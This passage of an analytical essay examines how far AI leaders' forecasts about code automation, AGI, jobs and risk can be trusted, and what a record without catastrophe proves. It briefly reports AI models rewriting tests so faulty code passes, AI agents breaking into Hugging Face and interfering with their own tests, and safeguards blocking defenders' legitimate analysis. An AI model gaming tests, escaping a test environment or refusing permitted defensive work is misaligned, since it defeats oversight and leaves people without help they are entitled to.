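| October 2025 | About 50% of the lines merged into shared code | Redwood Research's estimate |
| January 2026 | "pretty much 100%" | Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, on X |
| June 2026 | 80% of production code | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 90% of code contributions | Anthropic's share prospectus |

Fortune (2026) quotes Cherny, *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports the June figure, and *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports the September figure. The measures differ, but the informal claims were well above the company's later official figures. The prospectus deserves the most weight because investors can sue over false statements in it.

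Amodei was right about the direction, but he was about a year too early for his own company and much further off for the wider industry. Another Fortune (2026) article put the share at most other businesses at about 20% to 40% in January. His second statement also missed its date, but the miss counts little against him because he said only "may".

Redwood Research read the first prediction as giving the event a 65% chance within six months. On that reading, Amodei's Brier score for it is 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. Redwood's author had expected the prediction to fail and estimated that he would have beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit", which means giving slightly more than twice the probability to what happened. A likelihood ratio of about two is only weak evidence against Amodei's forecasting, so this one miss shouldn't change anyone's opinion much. Redwood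 guessed that Anthropic would reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, which also looks slightly too early.

The post is more critical of what Amodei said afterwards. When his interviewer, Marc Benioff, asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". He did not clearly withdraw the words "absolutely true", and journalists repeated them. When a leader won't concede a miss, outsiders have to check the result of every later forecast themselves, which makes those forecasts harder to use.

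Even a correct answer would have been less informative than it seemed, because AI can write a lot of code that nobody would have paid a person to write. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But that autumn, the evaluator METR estimated that the company was making AI progress only about twice as fast as its historical rate.

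### Superintelligence, AGI and scientific discovery

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, collects AI predictions every year and grades them when they fall due. All the predictions in the table except Amodei's come from her list, and the table shows where each stood in early December 2026.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
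| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Right in some fields | Missed |
| Musk, 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything", by "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Right in some fields | Almost certain to miss |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Right | On time |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and able to do any remote work | 2027 to 2029 | Right so far | Open |
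| Altman, 2025 | "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Right so far | Open |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI that can "invent their own hypotheses", in about three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | Unclear | Open |

OpenAI's prediction was too cautious. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. Those results don't show whether the prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was right, because he required AI to come up with new conjectures, "not just prove existing ones". His definition is useful because it excludes results that people might otherwise have counted as success.

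People disagree about what AGI means, so in January 2029 Altman's prediction could be right by one definition and wrong by another. Amodei gave a probability, "maybe 70 or 80 percent", but his timeline of "another two years, three years, maybe four years" leaves the deadline uncertain. Reading his forecast as 75% by March 2029 gives him a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

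Forecasts that express probability in words are also hard to score. The forecaster Peter Wildeford predicted in 2025 that a data centre using at least one gigawatt of power would "very likely" be fully operational before mid-2026. The threshold and date are clear, but the penalty for being wrong is 0.49 if "very likely" means 70% and 0.90 if it means 95%.

Musk's "for sure" is easy to score because it implies a probability of 100%, so a miss receives the maximum penalty of 1. He has also postponed the predicted date as it approached. Someone who predicts every year that superintelligence will arrive the next year will be right once if it ever arrives.

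Leaders sometimes also control the outcome they predict. Amodei said in March 2025 that Anthropic's models might reach the third level of the company's safety scale that year. They did, but Anthropic decides when a model has reached that level.

### The job forecasts

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The next month Altman said that "a lot of jobs will go away", without giving a number or a date. A year later, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* that both had retreated from these claims.

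Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" and had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, though he added that it still might. His timing was too early, and whether AI will eliminate those jobs is unsettled. Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no significant change in the mix of occupations or in how long people stayed unemployed in the jobs most exposed to AI.

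Amodei's retreat is less obvious. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job" and becomes far more productive. But he had said much the same in March 2025, two months before his warning. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that programmers would become more productive as long as AI could not do some parts of their work, and that AI would eventually take over those parts too. The 2026 remark repeats the first half of that argument, and his original forecast runs until 2030.

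Hiring at his own company offers some support for it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. But this is one unusual firm, and a smaller share of junior hires is far from eliminating half of all such jobs.

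Rogelberg points out that both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of around $1 trillion. A company about to go public has a reason to sound reassuring about jobs. But the earlier warnings also had commercial value, because they implied that the product could replace expensive staff. A commercial motive could explain either forecast, so it does little to help us choose between them, but it is a good reason to prefer evidence that the companies don't control, such as employment statistics.

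### What a list of mistakes can prove

People collect striking predictions, so the ones above are not a representative sample. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 on her lists overestimated progress, but she notes that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable short-term predictions.

A 2022 dispute shows how much selection matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could destroy humanity, had begun to write as if it almost certainly would. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, responded with six examples of what he saw as overconfidence. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI beyond human level, "probably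 around 2008 or 2010". In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers achieving a sudden breakthrough with little computing power. The other three examples are more disputable because they depend on how strong one thinks his arguments were.

Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and wrote that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky's admirers had a very high opinion of him and Yudkowsky often drew attention to his successes. He concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time.

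The list refutes the idea that Yudkowsky is always right and shows that he has been very confident about technologies that did not arrive, but we can't tell from it how often he is wrong. A perfectly calibrated person who makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence should get about six wrong, and a critic could fill a similar post with those misses. We also need to know how other people did on the same questions. Hanson's emphasis on computing power and data has held up better, but Garfinkel mentions in a footnote that Hanson had praised Cyc, a hand-written store of common sense that now looks like a dead end.

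Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most people without a list of failures never made any big claims. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different abilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Ngo thought that halving one of Yudkowsky's probabilities would rarely change a decision about which research to fund. Rohin Shah, another researcher, thought the size of the probability mattered much more. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000, but if the risk is below 50%, it matters in most futures.

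Ngo is persuasive about whose arguments to read, and Garfinkel is persuasive about whose numbers to use. Ngo also cited the effective altruism community's move towards Yudkowsky's views, but this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction because Yudkowsky helped persuade that community.

### Records kept from the start

Writing down a set of forecasts in advance and grading all of them avoids selection bias. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has done this since 2018. It makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, never edits their wording, and publishes a verdict on each with a reason. Of the 69 predictions it has graded, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

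A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The forecasters say that most of their predictions were about unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing, and that they could have scored better by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. This is a fair defence, but they gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether they were overconfident.

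In July 2026 they broke down the earlier forecasts by topic, counting partial hits as half:

| Topic | Forecasts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Biology, safety and media | 3 each | 67% each |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

The authors infer that they predict technology and the companies that build it better than they predict deals and governments. That is plausible, but the samples are small. They score 67% on industry and research combined, and 41% on their three weakest topics combined. If they were equally good at every topic, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in 15, and we chose which topics to compare after seeing the results.

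Many of their misses were only early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Amodei's prediction about code was also early. These forecasts were useful for deciding whether to prepare for a development, but they would have misled someone deciding when to do so.

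In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. She graded them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Of the first five, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably write a simple visual novel. She had found no clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party or making a coherent four-minute film from a single paragraph. Of the harder tasks, she counted only a publishable mathematics paper as done, and only "in spirit", because AI had proved the results but might not have explained them well enough for a journal.

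On those verdicts, her Brier score would be 0.22. It would fall to 0.10 if AI manages the party and the film by the end of December. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives only probabilities of 80% and 20% should expect a score of 0.16, and luck typically moves the average of ten such forecasts by about 0.08 either way. Ten forecasts are therefore too few to show whether Cotra is well calibrated. She thinks AI reached these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, although several people she respects had told her in January that she was too optimistic about AI's abilities.

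Epoch AI and two other groups analysed a survey of many forecasters' predictions for AI in 2025 and found errors in both directions. The forecasters expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software skills, but the best result was 81%. They underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public forecast, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but each thought it more likely than not that this would happen later. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction.

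In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. In the scenario, the SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%.

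Forecasters who grade their own predictions can choose how to score them. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, could have averaged its 15 predictions one by one, which would have given a pace of 75%. It averaged by category instead because seven of the 15 were about computing power, and this produced a lower figure. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, was more favorable and found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September. The group published its data and method, which matters more than who does the grading.

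The group has also revised its forecasts in both directions, later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a lab would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved the group's dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A good forecaster's revisions should go in both directions over the long run, because someone who can tell that their next revision will be a postponement, as Musk's have been, should make it now.

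The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in February the same group had graded AI's effect on the speed of research as behind schedule.

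The evidence for this is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, and it would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The revised forecast therefore depends heavily on one uncertain number from one company. It may also be difficult to grade, because no lab is likely to dismiss all its human researchers to test it. The forecasters could make grading easier by stating in advance which measurements would count as a miss.

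## Does foresight about AI progress carry over to judgement about risk?

Most of the leaders' dated predictions are about what AI will be able to do. Governments also need to know how much harm it could cause, and a good record of predicting progress helps with that only if people who are good at predicting progress are also better at judging AI's dangers.

### The case for trusting the early believers

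In 2015 Matthews reasoned that if AI were dangerous, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Neither was happening. He now thinks both groups were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or had little reason to try. Several people he met at the conference went on to stake their careers on AI becoming enormously important, which he thought at the time was a bad bet.

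Matthews also gives more recent examples. He says Cotra and Wildeford made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, and erred mostly by expecting AI companies to earn much less than they did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, companies were on course to spend $650 billion to $700 billion.

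Matthews doesn't conclude that these people are right about everything. He still thinks economic growth of 30% a year is unlikely, for instance, but he no longer dismisses the idea. (He works for a funder of AI safety research, formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he is not a neutral observer.)

People who thought powerful AI was centuries away had little reason to study its dangers, while those who expected it sooner spent years studying them and predicted some correctly. In 2016 Amodei, Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of their examples was a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so switches off its own vision. AI models now cheat in much the same way, for example by rewriting a test so that a faulty program passes. So two people who later co-founded a frontier lab did foresee a safety problem. But it is easier to predict that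 a fault will occur than how much damage it will do.

### Two probabilities in one warning

The chance of a catastrophe from powerful AI is the chance that such AI arrives, multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe if it does. Suppose that in 2015 a sceptic put the chance of arrival at 5% and a worried believer put it at 60%, while both put the chance of a catastrophe after arrival at 20%. The sceptic's overall estimate was 1% and the believer's was 12%. If powerful AI arrives, both should raise their estimate to 20%, and the believer's original estimate was much closer to that.

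A calm believer might also have given powerful AI a 60% chance of arriving, but put the risk at 1% if it did. Its arrival supports both believers equally, so it doesn't help us decide whether the remaining risk is 20% or 1%. Matthews's argument therefore works well against people who ignored the risk because they didn't expect the technology. It is much less useful for choosing among people who did expect it, a group that includes all the heads of the frontier labs.

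Even founders of the same company have differed over what to do about AI risk. In a 2024 essay excerpted in *GPT2 five years on*, Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, argued against building policy on "a very confident risk model". He opposed proposals to license AI developers or halt development worldwide, because governments rarely give power back. In 2026 Amodei asked for government authority to block risky training. AI had become far more capable in between, and Clark may have changed his mind. But in 2024 nobody could have worked out which policy to support just from knowing that Anthropic's founders had been right about scaling.

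Being open to strange predictions doesn't make someone a good forecaster. Matthews mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists whose forecasts went badly wrong. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, recalls reviewing well-known futurists' predictions in 2022 and finding both the predictions and the reasoning generally poor.

Being right about progress also doesn't show that the believers' safety work helped. Companies that want to sell reliable products would probably have paid for some of that research anyway. The blogger henryaj argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that the believers even helped create the danger. Amodei and Paul Christiano, another early believer, co-invented a method of training models on human feedback. They intended it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Others in the movement worked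 out how predictably models improve with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. But henryaj concedes that all this might have happened without them. Google's large investment in computing power suggests that much of it would have, though perhaps later.

### Forecasters who answered both kinds of question

The most direct test comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted both short-term events and the risk of human extinction. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities that each group gave to what AI actually achieved:

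| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each result two to four times as much probability. All four results reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so multiplying the four ratios together, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, would overstate the evidence. The true ratio is probably closer to 3 to 1.

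The experts, who were less wrong about progress, were also more worried, as Matthews would expect. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. But among individual forecasters, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

Foresight about AI progress could still carry over to judgement about risk. The accuracy scores also covered subjects such as the price of green hydrogen, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly, which could hide a modest relationship. But given this result, we can't yet settle the argument about extinction by comparing the two sides' short-term scores.

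### What kind of skill transfers?

Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting political forecasts from experts. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that these experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, yet their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each of three outcomes an equal chance. They were no more accurate in their own field than outside it. They did easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, which people who dismiss experts tend to leave out.

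Econlib (2005) objects that Tetlock avoided questions that experts would consider dumb, so he mostly tested experts on questions they disagreed about. That is a fair criticism of anyone who uses his results to dismiss expertise in general. The objection matters less for catastrophic AI risk, because experts disagree about that too.

More encouragingly, Tetlock found that forecasters who did well on short-term questions also did well on long-term questions and on subjects outside their expertise, according to a summary by CXO Advisory. A general ability to assign probabilities seems to transfer better than subject knowledge does. An AI leader who scored well on many varied forecasts would therefore deserve some trust in their judgement about risk, but a leader who has only built a successful lab has not shown that they can assign probabilities well.

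Subject knowledge can still help, even decades ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 when forecasting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters (lower is better). On border changes, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. The samples were small, with only 15 nuclear specialists across both years.

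Everyone overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but nuclear specialists did so less than the others. The researchers had suspected that the specialists would exaggerate the danger because it made their own work seem important. The result is a useful reply to people who assume that AI safety researchers must be exaggerating because their careers depend on the risk.

Psychologists have also tested whether people who perform well give better advice. *Tips From the Top*, by David Levari and two colleagues, describes experiments with 8,693 participants. In one, 100 people played six rounds of a word game and then wrote advice for later players. Another 2,085 people played, some after reading advice from a randomly chosen adviser. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* reports that the advice helped, but the best players' advice helped no more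 than advice from the rest. A study with darts had similar results. Readers still rated the best players' advice more highly without knowing who had written it, apparently because it contained more suggestions.

These experiments were about advice on how to do something. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, points out that a billionaire who can't teach investing may still know which shares to buy. A government that asks an AI executive about danger wants an assessment, not a lesson in running a lab, so the experiments are only weak evidence against listening to the executive. They are a better reason not to be impressed when an executive offers many proposals.

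### Feedback in months, or never

*Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) helps explain why expert intuition is reliable in some fields and not in others. Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and nurses whose instincts are often excellent. They agreed that reliable intuition needs an environment regular enough to contain useful clues, and enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, because people who have never had such feedback can feel just as sure.

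In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), Moore, Swift and colleagues point out that Tetlock's experts lacked prompt feedback. Their own study covered 2,860 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, who predicted events that mostly resolved within months. They were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points on average, and by 1 point if they had training and worked in teams.

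Forecasts of AI capabilities can meet these conditions. A lab predicts how well a larger model will perform, trains it, and learns within months whether the prediction was right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away for this reason, but treats forecasting over much longer periods as an unsolved problem.

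Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases to learn from, so even the wording of a question can change their answers a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers know far more than those graduates, but they have had no more feedback about catastrophes.

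Kahneman and Klein add that most professionals are skilled at only some of their tasks. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts and poor at spotting fraud. An AI researcher may know how a model will behave in a test but not how criminals or governments will use it. The State of AI Report's forecasters similarly did better on industry than on geopolitics. Labs do get regular feedback on some dangers. They learn within days when users get round a safeguard, so their staff can become experts on that kind of failure.

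### GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce false news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages over nine months, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academics thought the warning was overblown and some suspected a publicity stunt.

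The critics were right about GPT-2 itself. Anyone could use it after November 2019, so OpenAI's caution can't explain why so little harm followed. By 2024, when Willison revisited the episode in *GPT-2 five years later*, training a similar model cost about $20.

The warning looks better as a forecast about language models in general. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models, though none had gained much of an audience by using them. Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019, compared the warning to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. That seems fair, but a warning five years early can waste a lot of effort, and it makes people less likely to believe the next one.

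When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, it wrote that it wasn't sure the decision was right. The delay did little harm, so it was reasonable even if serious misuse was unlikely. In 2025, however, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as outsized caution, from a time when it expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replied that nobody had based the decision on that expectation. He said that the staged release was an early form of the gradual approach OpenAI now recommends, and that many security experts had thanked the company for it. He worried that the new account would lead people to demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting.

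### Later warnings

A warning is easier to judge if we check separately whether AI gained the dangerous ability and whether anyone came to harm. The warnings discussed here are prominent examples, so they can't give us a success rate.

| Warning | Did AI gain the ability? | Did the harm follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023: AI could manipulate voters before the 2024 US election | Largely | No sign of a large effect |
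| Amodei, July 2023: a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks | Probably in part | No known attack |
| OpenAI, December 2025: each new model might be able to break into well-defended computer systems | Yes, by July 2026 | Yes |

After the major elections of 2024, Meta reported that AI content on political and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified. This counts only partly against Altman's warning, because he was especially concerned about AI persuading people in private conversations, which fact-checkers don't see.

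Amodei predicted the timing of the ability well. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In a small trial, people who used the model wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. But Anthropic ran the trial itself, and someone with a good plan is still far from having a working weapon.

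OpenAI's warning came true fastest. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had foreseen this hacking ability but had warned mainly about criminals misusing the models.

Safeguards also hindered the response to that attack. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted by henryaj, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff used GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model, instead. Judging risk well therefore includes predicting what a safeguard will stop defenders from doing.

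### When a warning changes the result

Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which gave them the disease and made his predictions come true. A safety warning can have the opposite problem, since people who act on it may prevent the harm that would have proved it right.

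Suppose one expert thinks a new model has a 30% chance of causing serious harm if nobody takes precautions, and another thinks the chance is 3%. If nobody takes precautions and no harm follows, the result favours the second expert by a ratio of 97 to 70, or about 1.4. If people instead take precautions that cut either risk by two thirds, to 10% and 1%, and no harm follows, the ratio is 99 to 90, or 1.1. The lack of harm is then very weak evidence about who was right, and more effective precautions would make it weaker still.

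Amodei's biological warning is hard to judge because Anthropic and other companies responded with safeguards. We would expect no attack if the safeguards worked, but also if they were never necessary. People who issue warnings should not get credit merely because nothing happened.

Cases where the precautions are absent can provide more evidence. People can remove the safeguards from models they download, and henryaj reports that a Chinese lab has released a downloadable model nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. If such models remain available for years without anyone using them in a biological attack, the case for a high risk will weaken. People who issue warnings could also say beforehand what they expect to happen with and without precautions.

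Tetlock and colleagues also scored their old forecasts against events that might have happened but didn't. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022, which the researchers considered moderately plausible, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. So a single event that could have gone either way can change who looks like the better judge of risk, even in a study with dozens of forecasts per person.

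### Seeing a danger and acting on it

OpenAI warned about its models' hacking abilities seven months before its agents escaped from a test. The cause may have been haste or simply an engineering mistake, but either way the company's accurate warning did not lead to adequate precautions. If a company has an 80% chance of noticing a danger and a 50% chance of acting on it once action requires sacrifices, it will respond properly only 40% of the time. A record of good warnings is evidence only about the company's chance of noticing a danger.

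Amodei's history is harder to interpret. henryaj quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of the planning for GPT-3, when Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with 10,000 advanced chips. Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model, while some colleagues argued for growing more gradually. He was already worried about AI risk. He may have thought this model was safe enough, or that careful people needed to stay ahead of careless ones, or he may have wanted to win. Each explanation implies something different about how he would act under pressure today, and his success with GPT-3 doesn't show which is right.

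The GPT-2 decision was easier, because OpenAI had no chatbot to sell in 2019 and gave up little by waiting. It is also unclear who should get the credit for it now. Clark and Amodei left to found Anthropic, and Brundage has left too. Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune in 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of superpowerful AI were gone. OpenAI may have lost these people's judgement about risk when they left.

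## What does a record without catastrophe show?

The leaders of AI labs can also point out that none of their models has caused a catastrophe. How much this shows depends on how many real chances of catastrophe there have been.

### The rule of three

Suppose every model release has the same unknown chance p of causing a catastrophe, and the releases are independent. The chance that n releases all pass safely is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

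(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

After 300 clean releases, the upper limit is 1%. The approximation works only above about 30 trials, so for ten releases we need the exact equation, which gives 26%. By this standard, ten clean releases do not rule out a one-in-four chance of catastrophe at each release.

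That doesn't make 26% a sensible estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends combining the record with whatever else is known. Likelihood ratios are better suited to this. The table shows how many times as likely a clean record is if the risk per release is the lower of two figures:

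| Risks compared | After 10 clean releases | After 300 clean releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 2.6 | Over a trillion |
| 0.1% and 1% | 1.1 | 15 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.3 |

Ten releases without a catastrophe are modest evidence against a 10% risk per release, but they hardly help us choose between 1% and 0.1%. A lab that released ten models a year would have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year if the risk per release were 1%, and about a 1% chance if it were 0.1%.

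### Why AI releases are not repeated trials

The rule of three works only if every trial carries the same risk, but each new AI model has new abilities. GPT-2 could not have carried out a cyberattack, so its harmless release in 2019 is no evidence about the risk from a model that can. If only the last two of a lab's ten releases were capable of causing a catastrophe, the record contains two trials, and the upper limit on the risk per trial is 78%.

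The way customers use models also changes. A model that only answers questions becomes more dangerous when customers let it send email and spend money. The releases are not independent either, because a lab trains successive models by similar methods, and the same hidden fault may affect several of them.

Engineers faced this problem with civil aircraft, whose critical systems are required to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that if we start out knowing nothing about a program and it runs for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running that long again. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, we would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

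Under the same assumptions, the four years without a catastrophe since the launch of ChatGPT would imply a one in five chance of an AI catastrophe in the next year. That estimate ignores what we know about AI, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast. But anyone who claims that the risk is far smaller needs evidence beyond this record, such as an understanding of how the models work or proof that the safeguards hold.

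A developer's record with earlier products is one possible source of confidence in a new one. If we start out knowing nothing about a method's chance of success, and it then succeeds n times out of n, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it treats the new product as similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They note that engineers in other fields gain confidence by changing a trusted design as little as possible. A lab that improves its models in small steps can therefore learn more from its record than one that makes large leaps.

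Rare faults are also hard to find by testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester with one copy would almost certainly never see such a fault, but if a million copies ran constantly, it would cause an error about every two days.

The rule of three also applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which means driving 8.8 billion miles.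 That would take the same fleet 400 years.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles of driving would be enough to test for them. Similarly, AI labs' chatbots have had so many conversations that their record is good evidence about common failures, such as insulting users. But that evidence doesn't extend to disasters that are much rarer or that require abilities only the newest models have.

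In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), the same two researchers accept that computers now let engineers simulate far more tests than in 1993, but they point out that people then have to worry about whether the tests are trustworthy. This is a serious concern when the system under test can interfere with the test, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July 2026.

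A record without catastrophe shows even less about foresight when the catastrophe would be human extinction. Survivorship bias in business leaves failed firms out of view, but after extinction nobody would be left to observe any record.

### Challenger's damaged seals

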